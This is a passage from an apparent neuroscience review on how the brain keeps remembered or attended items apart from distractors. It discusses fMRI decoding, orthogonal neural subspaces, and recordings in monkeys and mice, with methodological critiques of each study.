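
If early visual cortex helps store what we have seen, it must do so while new images keep arriving. Most human evidence on this problem comes from fMRI, which covers far more of the brain than electrodes do, but each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons.

### Reading a remembered orientation from voxels

In a typical experiment, a person in a scanner sees a grating (a patch of parallel stripes) for half a second and has to remember its orientation for ten seconds or more. The delay is long because the blood signal lags several seconds behind the neurons' activity. Each voxel, a cube about 2 mm wide, contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a voxel may contain slightly more cells that prefer some orientations than others, so its signal varies a little with the orientation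 of the stripes. A decoder combines these small biases across many voxels. If it can identify the orientation late in the delay, on trials it was not trained on, the area still carries information about the grating.

Some groups use an inverted encoding model, which describes each voxel's response as a weighted sum of hypothetical channels, each tuned to one orientation. After estimating the weights, researchers run the model backwards to get the channel responses from a new voxel pattern. These responses form a curve over all orientations, and its "fidelity" measures how strongly it points to the remembered one. A model trained while people look at gratings can detect a memory only if the memory's format resembles that of perception, whereas a model trained on data from the memory delay can also detect other formats.

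A voxel adds up the activity of its neurons, so it is itself a readout with a null space. Suppose one voxel sums neurons 1 and 2 and another sums neurons 3 and 4:

| Memory code in the neurons | Distractor code in the neurons | Angle between them | Voxel patterns | Angle between voxel patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 90° | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0° |
| (5, −4, 5, −5) | (5, −5, 5, −4) | 8.5° | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° |
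| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 90° | (0, 0) and (2, 2) | None, because the memory is invisible |

Signals in real voxels rarely cancel this completely, but the angle between voxel patterns can still be larger or smaller than the angle between the neurons' codes. Voxel patterns also can't show whether the same neurons carry both codes. In *The human posterior parietal cortices orthogonalize the representation of different streams*, Xu (2024) acknowledges that two separate groups of neurons and one shared population would give the same fMRI result.

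### Where memory survives distraction

According to the sensory recruitment model, the visual areas that process an image also store its details. According to the frontoparietal account, storage is in frontal and parietal cortex, and memory signals in visual areas are a side effect. Yörük and Tamber-Rosenau (2026), in *The oblique effect in visual working memory is enhanced by distraction*, describe an experiment by Bettencourt and Xu (2016) that supported the frontoparietal account. Participants remembered a grating's orientation, and on some trials pictures of faces or gazebos appeared during the delay. Bettencourt and Xu could decode the orientation from the superior part of the intraparietal sulcus (IPS), a groove in parietal cortex, with or without distractors. They could not decode it from early visual cortex when participants knew that distractors were coming, yet participants remembered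 the grating just as well. They concluded that people can stop using visual cortex for storage without impairing their memory.

Rademaker, Chunharas and Serences (2019) challenged this conclusion in *Coexisting representations of sensory and mnemonic information in human visual cortex*, using a more sensitive memory test. Participants rotated a line to match the remembered orientation, so the test registered small errors, whereas the earlier task offered only two possible answers. In the first experiment, six people remembered a grating's orientation for 13 seconds. For 11 of those seconds, the screen was blank or showed either visual noise or a second grating with an unrelated orientation.

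Neither distractor affected recall, and a model trained on perception recovered the remembered orientation from V1 to V4 in all three conditions. On trials with a grating distractor, it also recovered the distractor's orientation from the same data. Fidelity was about equal for the two orientations in V1 and V2, but in V3 and V4 it fell for the distractor relative to the remembered orientation. The remembered orientation's fidelity was no lower with a grating distractor than with a blank screen, which is evidence against people having represented only the remembered orientation on some trials and only the distractor on others.

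In the second experiment, the distractors were gratings or pictures that flickered on and off. Seven people took part, including three from the first experiment. This time distractors impaired recall, and the memory's fidelity fell in V1 to V4. Rademaker and colleagues attribute the difference to the flicker. The gratings in the first experiment reversed contrast, so every point on the screen averaged out to grey. The flickering gratings appeared with a new phase each time and were harder to ignore.

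In the IPS, the model trained on perception decoded neither the remembered orientation nor the distractor's. A model trained on the delay decoded the remembered orientation equally strongly with and without distractors, but not the distractor's orientation. If people answered from this parietal signal alone, it's hard to see why distractors would impair their recall without weakening the signal. But this comparison uses group averages, and a coarse parietal code could stay intact while people lose the precision that the test measured.

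Hallenbeck, Sprague and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory representations in visual cortex mediate distraction effects*, looked for a link on single trials. Seven people remembered the location of a dot for 12 seconds and then looked at where it had been. On 70 percent of trials they also had to judge, partway through the delay, which way a patch of moving dots was rotating. The patch was not strictly a distractor, because the task required attention to it. It made the eye movements slower and less precise. The fidelity of the memory dipped in visual, parietal and frontal areas while the patch's location appeared in the same signals. The memory signal then recovered, but only partly in V1 to V3 and the IPS.

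When the patch was within 12 degrees of the remembered location around the circle of possible locations, people's answers shifted towards it. The location decoded from V1 to V3 late in the delay predicted these errors from trial to trial, and no other region's signal did so significantly. But the difference between regions was not significant (p = 0.078), so the result is stronger evidence for a role of visual cortex than against a role of parietal cortex. *Memory recall errors reflect interacting sensory and mnemonic representations* (Kular and Serences, 2026) also links recall errors to interactions between sensory and memory signals, and describes the sensory and frontoparietal accounts as compatible.

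The orientation decoded from brain activity can shift even when the memory itself has not changed. In *Flexible Coding of Visual Working Memory Representations during Distraction*, an irrelevant grating always differed from the target by 40 to 50 degrees, and the orientation decoded from V1 to V3 afterwards was shifted toward the distractor. Rademaker and colleagues object that the two signals cannot be assessed independently because the two orientations were tied together. If a voxel pattern is the sum of an unchanged memory signal and a leftover distractor signal, the decoded orientation will lie between the two.

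Yörük and Tamber-Rosenau used behavioural evidence to address the dispute. People judge horizontal and vertical lines more accurately than diagonal ones, and this "oblique effect" arises in early visual cortex. If distraction made people rely on parietal cortex, the effect should shrink. Instead it grew, whether or not the experimenters applied a weak current through the scalp. This is indirect evidence against a complete move to parietal storage.

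### Object memories in parietal cortex

A target and a distractor can therefore be present in the same visual area at once. Xu examined how the brain keeps them apart, using pictures of bikes, couches, coat hangers and shoes. In the first experiment, 14 people saw one picture for half a second. After a short blank period, either the screen stayed blank for 10 seconds or 20 pictures of a different kind of object appeared one after another. The participants then saw either the original picture or a similar one of the same kind, such as another bike, and judged whether it matched. They were right 94 percent of the time both with and without distractors.

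The main analysis trained a decoder to tell remembered bikes from remembered hangers on trials with couches as distractors. It then tested the decoder on the same two targets, with either couches or shoes as distractors. In V1 to V4 and in the object areas further along the visual pathway, accuracy was significantly lower when the distractor changed. In three higher parietal areas, IPS2 to IPS4, it did not drop, and the difference between these areas and the visual ones was significant. Comparing trials with and without distractors showed a similar difference between the parietal and visual areas.

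Xu also measured angles in a three-dimensional space containing four points, one for each combination of two targets (bike and hanger) and two distractors (couches and shoes). The analysis used a decoder's accuracy for each pair of conditions as the distance between their points. One line connected bike to hanger with couches as distractors, and another connected bike to hanger with shoes as distractors.

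| Areas | Angle between the two target lines, different distractors | Angle between the two target lines, with and without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V4 | 73° | 76° |
| Object areas | 63° | 85° |
| IPS2 to IPS4 | 0° | 1° |

In this analysis, an angle near zero supports orthogonality because the line between the targets keeps its direction when the distractor changes. However, parallel target lines don't imply a right angle between target and distractor. For example, bike and hanger could lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0) with couches as distractors, and at (2, 2) and (6, 2) with shoes. The target lines are parallel, but changing the distractor moves both points at 45 degrees to them. The angles in the table therefore show that target and distractor add without interacting. Cross-decoding would reveal the overlap in this example, because a boundary halfway between bike and hanger with couches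 passes through the point for bike with shoes. Cross-decoding accuracy did not drop in IPS2 to IPS4.

The angles in the table come from averages that each left out one participant. Any two of these averages share 12 of their 13 people, so they differ much less than independent measurements would. For a simple mean, treating them as independent inflates the t statistic 13-fold. If the same factor applied here, the smallest t statistic reported for the contrast between parietal and visual areas would fall from 32 to about 2.5. Angles calculated separately for each person also differed significantly, averaging less than 20 degrees in IPS2 to IPS4 and more than 40 in the other areas, so the contrast doesn't depend on the leave-one-out averages.

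The second experiment replaced the distractor with another memory. Twelve people saw two objects one after the other in the same place and had to remember both, in any order. While they viewed the pictures, the code for one object in the visual areas depended on which object accompanied it. Later in the delay, a decoder trained on one pairing worked equally well on another in both visual and parietal areas. Xu suggests that feedback from areas such as parietal cortex separates the two memories. However, both pictures were also gone by then, so visual cortex no longer had strong sensory responses that could interact.

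All these decoders distinguished object categories, but the participants had to remember which particular bike they had seen. A parietal signal for "bike" would survive a stream of distracting shoes even if the details needed for the answer were lost. The finding is strong evidence for a stable code for the object's category, but weaker evidence that this code protected the response.

### Separate codes in early visual cortex

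The experiment on objects tested whether the target's code changes with the distractor. *Transformed Visual Working Memory Representations in Human Occipitotemporal and Posterior Parietal Cortices* (Xu, 2025) used the same recordings to test whether target and distractor share a code. Xu trained a decoder to distinguish bikes from hangers when they were distractors, then tested it on the same categories as remembered targets. The distractors were on the screen and produced stronger signals in visual areas, so if the code were shared, this decoder should have done better than one trained on memories. It did worse in both visual and parietal cortex. Both kinds of signal came from the same delay, whereas earlier comparisons of perception and memory usually used separate scans with different tasks, which could by itself reduce transfer.

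In *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the gratings data of Rademaker and colleagues and found a similar separation. The distractor's code was stable while the distractor was visible, and the target's code on the same trials was mostly stable too. But in early visual cortex, decoders trained on either the target or the distractor were less accurate when tested on the other.

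To compare the codes geometrically, the researchers sorted trials into four groups by target orientation, averaged the voxel patterns over the delay, and took the plane in which the four averages differed most. They did the same for the distractor. Since noise alone separates two estimates of one plane, they calculated

excess angle = angle between target and distractor planes − angle between two estimates of the same plane

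The excess was significantly above zero in both experiments (p = 0.0297 in the first and p < 0.001 in the second). So the planes differ, but they aren't necessarily orthogonal. The analysis used a software function that returns the largest principal angle, which can be wide even if the planes share a direction.

The excess was smaller in the second experiment, in which distractors impaired recall, and Degutis and colleagues suggest that the codes overlap more when people get distracted. This would give the orthogonal-subspace account the link between geometry and behaviour that it needs. But noise could explain the smaller excess more simply. Memory decoding was poorer in that experiment even without distractors, and noisier estimates of the planes leave less room for an excess. If two estimates of the same plane are already 75 degrees apart, the excess can't be more than 15. The researchers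 describe the difference between experiments as only nominal, and say that the relation to behaviour on single trials remains to be tested.

The target's format did not differ significantly between trials with a grating distractor and trials with a blank delay, although the researchers had expected the memory to change its code to avoid the distractor. The memory seems to have had a different code from the incoming image all along. Noise distractors did change the format. In V2 and V3AB, a decoder trained on noise trials recovered information that one trained on blank delays had missed.

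The conference poster *Distracted but not defeated* (Wennberg, Adam and Serences, 2025) reports a change in the format of memory under distraction from V1 onwards. Eight people remembered the location of a flickering checkerboard, and on half the trials similar checkerboards flickered elsewhere during the delay. Recall and decoding were equally good in both conditions. However, decoders worked better on the type of delay they were trained on, whether blank or with distractors. The IPS did not show this pattern.

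| Study | Remembered item | Early visual cortex | Parietal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallenbeck and colleagues | Location | Code before the distractor still works afterwards | Same |
| Xu | Object | Code changes with the distractor | No change in IPS2 to IPS4 |
| Degutis and colleagues | Orientation | Changes with noise in some areas, but not with gratings | No clear change |
| Wennberg and colleagues | Location | Code changes when distractors are present | No change |

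The parietal results agree better than the visual ones. Both studies of memory for location tested visual cortex with flickering or moving stimuli but reached different conclusions about whether the code changes, so the type of remembered item can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also made different comparisons. Hallenbeck and colleagues mainly tested whether the original code returned after a brief interruption, while Wennberg and colleagues compared delays with and without distractors.

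Memory and sensory signals can compete even when their codes are separate. In *Manipulating attentional priority creates a trade-off between memory and sensory representations*, Rademaker and Serences showed participants a distractor grating that changed slightly in contrast and orientation during the memory delay. On different trials, participants had to ignore the grating, detect a change in its contrast or detect a change in its orientation. The memory's fidelity in early visual cortex was highest when they ignored the distractor, lower when they attended to its contrast and lowest when they attended to its orientation. The distractor's fidelity followed the opposite order, although the stimulation was the same in all three conditions. As with the memory and the motor plan in monkey prefrontal cortex, orthogonal codes wouldn't prevent this trade-off if the two signals share a limited supply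 of attention or neural activity.

### Why a decoder may not transfer

The difference between perceptual and memory codes in visual cortex could be the human counterpart of the rotation in mouse auditory cortex, but several other processes would also stop a decoder trained on one code from working on the other.

The decoder may fail to transfer because memory and distractor signals occupy different cortical layers. Signals from the eyes reach V1 mainly in its middle layer, while feedback from other areas arrives in the layers above and below. Degutis and colleagues cite high-resolution scans in which memory activated the upper and deeper layers more, and perception activated the middle layer more. If cells in different layers carry the memory and the distractor, their codes are orthogonal without any rotation. But a 2 mm voxel spans much of the cortex's thickness. If all layers had the same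 orientation map, both signals would produce the same voxel pattern and the decoder would transfer. So layers can explain the failure only if their orientation maps differ or the voxels sample them unevenly.

The two signals might also use different spatial patterns within the same map of the visual field. *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* presents evidence that a remembered orientation takes the form of a line across this map, at the same angle as the grating. The response to a visible grating depends partly on the edges of its window, but the memory does not. A decoder trained on a visible distractor could therefore rely on edge effects that are absent from the memory. *Perception and memory have distinct spatial tuning properties in human visual cortex* also reports differences in spatial precision, but for pictures recalled from long-term memory. Its informal comparison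 with earlier studies suggests that reconstructions from working memory are about as precise as those from perception.

Eye movements are harder to rule out. If people let their gaze drift along the remembered orientation, a visible distractor would move across the retina, and the response to it would depend on the memory. The same drift would have a much smaller effect on a blank screen, so a decoder trained in one condition might fail in the other even if the memory code had not changed. Gaze could also make a code look stable, because activity in parietal cortex varies with eye position. If people looked at a slightly different place for each target, that difference would persist when the distractor changed. In the eye traces that Hallenbeck and colleagues show, gaze stayed at the centre during distraction. Ruling out smaller drifts would require testing whether the remembered item can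 be decoded from eye position.

A memory might also become more categorical, storing "tilted left" rather than an exact angle. *A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy* describes such a shift from early to later visual areas during working memory but not during perception. If two gratings at 20 and 40 degrees produce clearly different activity patterns when visible but nearly the same pattern in memory, a decoder that relies on that difference will do badly on memories, whether or not the memory code has rotated away from the distractor's. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing the distances between activity patterns for remembered orientations with those for visible ones, because a categorical code would change these distances and a pure rotation would not.

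## Targets and distractors in attention and cognitive control

In most of the memory experiments, the target had left the screen before the distractor appeared. In attention tasks, both appear at once, so the brain has no time to move one signal into a different code before the other arrives. Any separation between the two signals has to exist from the start or develop within a few hundred milliseconds.

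The evidence from such tasks is mixed. Brain scans of people showed nearly orthogonal codes for target and distractor features, but recordings from monkeys searching a display showed partly overlapping codes for target and distractor locations.

### Colour and motion in the same dots

Ritz and Shenhav scanned 29 people as they watched moving dots in two colours and pressed a left or right key to show which colour was more common. The dots' motion was the distractor, because people tend to press the key on the side a stimulus moves towards. The share of dots in the more common colour varied from 65 to 95 percent. The motion varied independently of colour, with up to 95 percent of the dots moving towards the side of either the correct or the wrong key. The median participant was right on 89 percent of trials. People were slower and less accurate when the colour majority was smaller and when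 the dots moved towards the side of the wrong key, and the two effects hardly interacted.

The analysis separates two properties of each feature. Coherence is how strong the feature is, whichever key it favours, while evidence is how strongly it favours one key over the other. The near-orthogonal codes in the intraparietal sulcus (IPS) discussed under noise correction were for coherence. But a distractor leads to the wrong key through its evidence, so the angle between the evidence codes matters more for protection against distraction.

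Those codes were also close to orthogonal, both in the IPS and in the neighbouring superior parietal lobule. The Bayes factors favoured a zero correlation by about 4.6 to 1 and 4 to 1, not far below the test's maximum of about 5 to 1. However, noise would also push the correlation towards zero, and the pattern for motion evidence was harder to detect than the one for colour evidence. The motion still distracted the participants, so if these codes shield the response, either the shielding is incomplete or the distractor gets through somewhere else, such as in the motor system.

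The two parietal areas differed in their patterns for coherence. In the superior parietal lobule, weak colour and strong motion produced similar patterns, as expected if the area tracks how demanding a trial is overall. The overlap was significantly smaller in the IPS (p = 0.006). Noise probably doesn't explain the smaller overlap, because the IPS had the more reliable pattern for colour coherence.

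In the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area involved in monitoring difficulty, the rear part responded more when the colour was weak. A region further forward responded more when the motion conflicted with the colour, but this effect was not significant after whole-brain correction (p = 0.08). In parietal cortex, by contrast, a comparison with simulations suggested that the same voxels carried both features, though not necessarily the same neurons.

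In other runs, the participants judged the motion and ignored the colour. This was easier, as they responded in 565 milliseconds on average instead of 725, and the colour did not distract them. Although the displays were the same, the coherence codes for both features practically disappeared, while the code for target evidence remained. The coherence codes therefore can't simply copy what was on the screen. Ritz and Shenhav suggest that they reflect how much priority each feature receives. If so, orthogonal codes would allow the brain to increase attention to colour without changing attention to motion. This purpose is different from keeping a distractor out of a readout, and we can't tell from the angle alone which of the two the codes serve.

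The researchers also linked the codes to performance. In frontal, parietal and visual areas, the pattern for stronger colour resembled the pattern on trials with fast, accurate answers, and the pattern for stronger motion resembled the one on trials with slow, inaccurate answers. This analysis doesn't test whether people with a wider angle between the two codes were less distractible.

As in motor cortex, protection depends on how the receiving circuit reads the activity. Suppose colour moves activity along (1, 0), motion moves it along (0, 1), and good performance corresponds to the direction (1, −1). A circuit that read activity along (1, −1) would respond to both features, even though their codes are perpendicular.

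The control might come from lateral prefrontal cortex. The voxels in visual cortex that followed activity there formed a pattern related to the coherence codes, and this relation weakened once the model included activity in the IPS. This fits a signal that travels from prefrontal cortex through the IPS to visual cortex, but the data are correlations and can't exclude the opposite direction.

### Interference from the previous task

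A previous task can also act as a distractor. People are usually slower for a while after switching tasks, an effect psychologists call a switch cost. Weber, Iwama and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Subspace partitioning in the human prefrontal cortex resolves cognitive interference*. They used electrodes inside the prefrontal cortex, which record electrical activity directly instead of inferring it from slower changes in blood flow.

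In one study, information about past and present task variables coexisted in prefrontal cortex, and competition between them was accompanied by a switch cost. The cost was much smaller when the past and present variables occupied distinct low-dimensional states. This is closer to evidence of shielding than the angle between subspaces alone, because the separation was associated with better performance.

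Recordings can't show that the separation caused the improvement, though. Someone who has prepared well for the new task might both separate the two states and respond faster. The states could also become more distinct because the old one fades. Distinct states need not be orthogonal, either. The interfering information had been relevant a moment earlier, like the unselected colour in Panichello and Buschman's experiment, so the brain had a reason to represent it.

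### A conspicuous distractor in visual search

In *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, two monkeys saw a picture of a target and, after a delay, had to find it among eight shapes. They could look around freely and got a reward for keeping their gaze on the target for 700 milliseconds. In some displays one shape, called a singleton, had a different colour from the other seven, such as red among green. Here the singleton was never the target, but its colour and position changed unpredictably.

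The monkeys were very good at ignoring the singleton. Their first eye movement went to it on 1.5 percent of trials in one animal and 1.4 percent in the other, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice among eight shapes. They also found the target faster when a singleton was present, because its obviously wrong colour left them one fewer shape to check. Median search times fell from 363 to 330 milliseconds in one monkey and from 694 to 541 in the other.

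The researchers recorded 534 units (single neurons or small groups of them) in the frontal eye field and 598 in the lateral intraparietal area, a parietal region that also helps direct gaze and attention. They compared responses to a singleton in a unit's receptive field with responses to an ordinary distractor there, on trials when the monkey first looked elsewhere. Between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the display appeared, responses to the singleton were 10.6 percent weaker in the frontal eye field and 4.3 percent weaker in the parietal area. About 37 percent of frontal units and 25 percent of parietal units showed significant suppression, while around 14 percent in each area responded more strongly to the singleton.

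The response to the singleton may have been weaker because the singleton was suppressed, or because the monkeys' search for the target's colour strengthened responses to the ordinary distractors, which shared that colour. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the singleton and its two neighbours the same but changed the other shapes so that the singleton no longer stood out. Frontal units still responded 8.4 percent less to it when it stood out, but parietal units showed no significant difference. The frontal eye field thus seems to suppress the singleton itself, whereas the smaller parietal effect may mostly come from stronger responses to the target's colour.

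The suppression did not completely block the singleton's signal. In both areas, one group of units responded more strongly to the singleton at first and less strongly later, so the signal had already arrived when suppression began. Averaging over all units would hide this sequence.

Frontal suppression was also associated with faster search. On the faster half of trials, the median frontal unit responded about 9 percent less to the singleton than on the slower half, while parietal responses did not differ. But frontal responses to ordinary distractors also fell by about 8 percent, so the association isn't specific to the singleton. It is unclear whether the suppression sped up the search. On fast trials, the monkey may have selected the target earlier, and that selection could have weakened the responses to everything else.

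### Overlap between the two location codes

The locations of the target and the singleton could both be decoded from both areas with more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five positions. In the frontal eye field, 45 percent of the units in this analysis encoded both locations, 32 percent only the singleton's and 6 percent only the target's. A suppressed distractor can therefore still be easy to locate from neural activity, because a reliably weaker response at one position identifies that position as well as a stronger one would.

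The researchers then fitted two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, one for each location. These captured 83 and 84 percent of the location-related variance in the frontal eye field and about 90 percent in the parietal area. In the frontal eye field, 17 to 18 percent of the variance for each location fell in the other location's subspace, as did 12 to 13 percent in the parietal area. A decoder could still read the location from this shared activity, so it was not just noise. Units that encoded both locations did not contribute more to it than other units did.

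The paper concludes that the codes are not orthogonal and suggests that the overlap could be a mechanism of interference. The first conclusion is well supported, especially since fitting the subspaces together tends to make overlap look smaller. The second is less certain, because cross-projected variance is the same whether the codes point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Suppose a target at the upper left raises a unit's firing by 10 spikes per second and a singleton there lowers it by 4. The two codes then lie on the same line but point in opposite directions. All the variance is preserved under cross-projection, yet the singleton makes the population's activity look less like its response to a target at the upper left, which would help the monkey avoid the singleton.

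In this case too, the singleton's location could be decoded from the activity that crossed over. Training a decoder on the target's location and applying it to the singleton would be more informative. The decoder should pick the singleton's position more often than chance if the overlap draws attention to the singleton, and less often than chance if the overlap repels attention.

The experiment's design may also produce some overlap in the opposite direction. The target is always at one of the seven positions the singleton doesn't occupy, so averaging trials by the singleton's position includes a seventh of the target's signal, with its sign reversed. If the two signals are equally strong, this accounts for about 2 percent of the variance, so it can explain only a small part of the overlap.

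The percentages also lack a chance baseline. If activity varied equally in 155 dimensions, roughly the number of frontal units in this analysis, two unrelated five-dimensional codes would share about 3 percent of their variance. In 28 dimensions they would share 18 percent. We therefore don't know whether the codes overlap more than unrelated codes would in the same population, or less.

The overlap was larger in the frontal eye field, where suppression was stronger and was associated with faster search. This fits protection through a weaker distractor signal better than protection through a wider angle between the codes. The researchers note that the codes might be orthogonal on fast trials and overlap only on slow ones, but they had too few trials to test this.

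### Different tasks, measures and thresholds

The human and monkey results look contradictory, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the answer:

| | Colour and motion in people | Visual search in monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| What the codes represent | Strength of, or evidence from, two different features | Locations of two objects |
| Dimensions per code | One | Five |
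| Signal | Blood oxygen in voxels over a whole trial | Spikes from 150 to 200 milliseconds after the display appeared |
| Measure of overlap | Correlation, which keeps its sign | Share of variance, which has no sign |
| Reason for calling the codes orthogonal or not | The data favour an average correlation of zero | Some variance crosses over and is decodable |
| Effect of the distractor on behaviour | Slower and less accurate responses | Faster search |

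The difference probably comes partly from the kind of information tested. A unit with a receptive field at the upper left receives input from any target or distractor that appears there, so we would expect the codes for target and distractor location to share some directions. Colour and motion reach parietal cortex through partly separate visual areas, which makes separate codes easier to produce. A fairer comparison would test two locations in people, or two features in monkeys.

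Whether codes count as orthogonal also depends on the threshold. Ritz and Shenhav found weak overlap between the coherence codes in higher dimensions of the IPS, but still describe the codes as orthogonal because the two largest components are enough for separate readouts. The search study used a stricter standard, under which any decodable overlap counts against orthogonality, and the IPS might have failed it. By a looser standard, the search study's own subspaces, which capture more than 80 percent of each signal, could pass as largely independent, and the paper describes them that way at one point. Tang and colleagues used an intermediate term, "minimally dependent", for memory and motor subspaces with small but significant interference.

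So the results don't refute each other, and the codes in both experiments may be partly separate. But neither result supports a simple rule that a wider angle between codes means less distraction. The motion impaired people's performance although its code was nearly orthogonal to the colour code, and the monkeys ignored the singleton although its code overlapped with the target's. Codes can overlap without causing much distraction because a readout can avoid the shared directions, and because a weak distractor signal does little harm even along them.

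### "Orthogonal" to the average firing rate

More recently, Zhang, Rungratsameetaweemana and Wang (2026) used the word in another sense in *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*. They analysed recordings from two visual areas, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), and two frontal areas in two monkeys. The monkeys saw a face or a house and then looked for a different picture of the same category among 11 items.

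The "orthogonal subspace" here is a plane perpendicular to the direction in which the population's average firing rate changes. In V4 and IT units that did not individually distinguish targets from distractors, the average rate did not separate the two either, but activity in this plane did. Information about the cue also lasted through the delay mainly in this plane. A population can therefore carry task information without changing its average firing rate.

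This does not establish the angle between a target code and a distractor code. With three neurons, the average rate changes along (1, 1, 1). A target that moves activity along (1, −1, 0) and a distractor that moves it along (2, −2, 0) both leave the average unchanged, yet their codes have the same direction. A target along (1, 0, 0) and a distractor along (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, yet both change the average. The comparison also favours the plane, because conditions can differ along two dimensions in the plane but only one in the average rate.

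In an analysis more closely related to distraction, Zhang and colleagues also compared the population's responses to six kinds of picture away from the centre of gaze, two of them targets and four distractors. The angles between these responses were wider when the monkey was looking at a target than when it was looking at a distractor, by about 29 degrees in V4, 15 in IT and 11 in lateral prefrontal cortex. Responses to the different distractors became more alike, and responses to targets became more distinct. This resembles the compression of irrelevant features in the richly trained networks of Flesch and colleagues, although the networks compressed a feature of a single stimulus and the monkeys' neurons compressed the differences between whole objects. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the change in angle, because it treats the 15 pairs of responses as independent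 although they come from only six patterns.

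## Tests through errors, learning and perturbation

As the attention experiments show, the angle between two codes doesn't by itself predict how well a subject resists distraction. If orthogonality does protect the response, we would expect to see:

- more overlap between the two codes on trials that end in an error than on correct trials
- a wider angle between the codes as an animal gets better at ignoring distractors
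- worse performance after an artificial push along the task subspace, but not after an equally large push in an orthogonal direction

Evidence from errors or learning would still be correlational, because whatever improves an animal's performance could also change the angle between the subspaces. Perturbing neural activity tests cause and effect, provided the experimenter knows in which direction the perturbation moves the activity.

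### Error trials

Trained animals make few errors, and the errors have several causes. For example, the drop in decoding that Tang and colleagues found on error trials could also mean that the monkey had stopped paying attention.

Comparing angles on correct and error trials is also biased against the prediction. With fewer trials, the estimates of the codes are noisier, and noise pushes the measured angles towards 90 degrees. Suppose the true angle is 70 degrees on correct trials and 60 on error trials. If the axes have a reliability of 0.9 on correct trials but only 0.4 on error trials, the measured angles are about 72 and 78 degrees. The codes would appear more orthogonal on error trials, even though they overlap more.

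One way to avoid this is to fit the axes on correct trials only, then measure how far the distractor moves activity along the memory axis on every trial. The account predicts that activity will move further before errors than before correct responses, and that the errors will be in the same direction as the movement.

### Cue and distractor codes during adolescence

Resistance to distraction improves during adolescence, so following animals as they grow up can test whether the angle widens at the same time. Zhu, Garin and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal measures of monkey brain structure and activity through adolescence*, tracked eight macaques from about age three to seven, roughly equivalent to ages 9 to 21 in people, and recorded 2,131 neurons in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Because the monkeys matured at different rates, the researchers counted each animal's age from the month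 when the growth plate in its shin bone closed. They call this point mid-adolescence, and it came at just under five years on average.

The monkeys saw a cue at one of eight locations and, after a delay, looked at where it had been. In one version of the task, they also had to ignore a distractor. In both versions, their eye movements became faster and more precise until around mid-adolescence.

The distractor analysis used 450 neurons from four of the monkeys, divided into 15 age intervals of 30 neurons each. For each interval, the researchers found one plane that represented the eight locations when the stimulus was a cue and another that represented them when it was a distractor. The angle between the planes grew until four months before mid-adolescence, then fell slightly and levelled off. It widened while the monkeys were improving, as the account predicts.

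Zhu and colleagues measured the angle in three principal components, where two random planes are 57 degrees apart on average. The example shown in the paper, from 20 months before mid-adolescence, had an angle of only 44 degrees. A smaller angle is plausible for a young monkey, since a neuron that responds to a light at one location would tend to do so whether the light is a cue or a distractor.

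The statistical test makes the change look more certain than it is. The researchers resampled each group of 30 neurons 500 times and fitted the age curve to all 7,500 resulting angles, but the data came from only 15 groups of neurons in four animals. Resampling each group 5,000 times would have made the p-value smaller without adding any data.

Many other properties of the neurons changed over the same years. Firing before the cue, for example, rose as the eye movements became more precise, with a correlation of −0.997 between firing and the scatter of the movements. Any two smooth curves that change early and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing alone doesn't show that the angle caused the improvement. The monkeys also became more precise when there was no distractor, so a better test would compare the angle at each age with how much the distractor worsened performance.

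Older monkeys had also practised more. Two other monkeys that began training as adults were more precise than the young ones had been after the same amount of training, so practice doesn't explain all of the improvement. But this comparison covers only behaviour, so practice might still have widened the angle.

Both planes describe responses to a visible stimulus, so a wide angle between them would help a circuit tell whether a light was a cue or a distractor. But to find out whether the distractor disturbs the memory, we would need the angle between the distractor plane and the plane that holds the location during the delay.

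### Mice learning two tasks at once

Albert Compte's group in Barcelona looked for the same change over weeks of training instead of years of growth. In a 2023 seminar, *Prefrontal mechanisms involved in learning distractor-resistant working memory in a dual task*, Compte reasoned that if orthogonal codes are necessary to avoid distraction, they should emerge as performance improves.

The mice smelled a sample odour and, after a delay, a test odour, and had to lick if the two belonged together. During the delay they also had to lick for one odour (Go) and hold back for another (No-Go). The Go and No-Go odours carry no information about the sample, but the mouse has to respond to them correctly, so they are not pure distractors.

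The group used calcium imaging to record two frontal areas, the prelimbic and anterior cingulate cortices. Early in training, activity before the Go or No-Go odour overlapped with both the sample subspace and the distractor subspace. Later it stayed within the sample subspace. In the group's network model, learning made the two subspaces orthogonal, and Compte reported that the angles measured in the mice supported this. When the researchers used light to inhibit the input from anterior cingulate to prelimbic cortex in well-trained mice, activity resembled that seen early in training.

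More recent presentations interpret the experiment differently. In *Learning to Compose*, a talk from the same project, Mahrach (2026) described nearly orthogonal subspaces for the sample odour, the test odour and the tendency to lick. The sample code stayed stable during training, while activity during the delay moved away from the region associated with licking. Most early errors were licks to a test odour that did not belong with the sample, and Go odours disrupted performance more than No-Go odours. Mahrach concluded that the mice's main difficulty was acting too soon rather than forgetting the sample.

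Such a shift could protect the response without any change in angle. Suppose the mouse licks whenever activity on a choice axis rises above 0, and a Go odour adds 0.5 to that activity. If activity during the delay is at −0.2, the odour raises it to 0.3 and the mouse licks at the wrong time. If training lowers the activity to −0.8, the odour raises it only to −0.3 and the mouse does not lick. But a correct lick then needs a stronger signal too.

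The group found this kind of trade-off in a geometric model of the task, where improving one task made the other worse. Mahrach (2026), in the poster *Low-dimensional attractor dynamics underlie flexible memory and action in mouse PFC*, reports that using light to shift the delay activity in either direction improved one task at the expense of the other. If the light had instead removed the odour memory's protection, we would expect it to harm that memory without helping the other task.

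The 2026 abstracts describe a stable sample code and don't mention an angle that grows with training, so the project offers less support for a widening angle than the 2023 talk suggested. The group seems to have presented the work only in talks and conference abstracts so far, and these don't give the angles or the number of mice.

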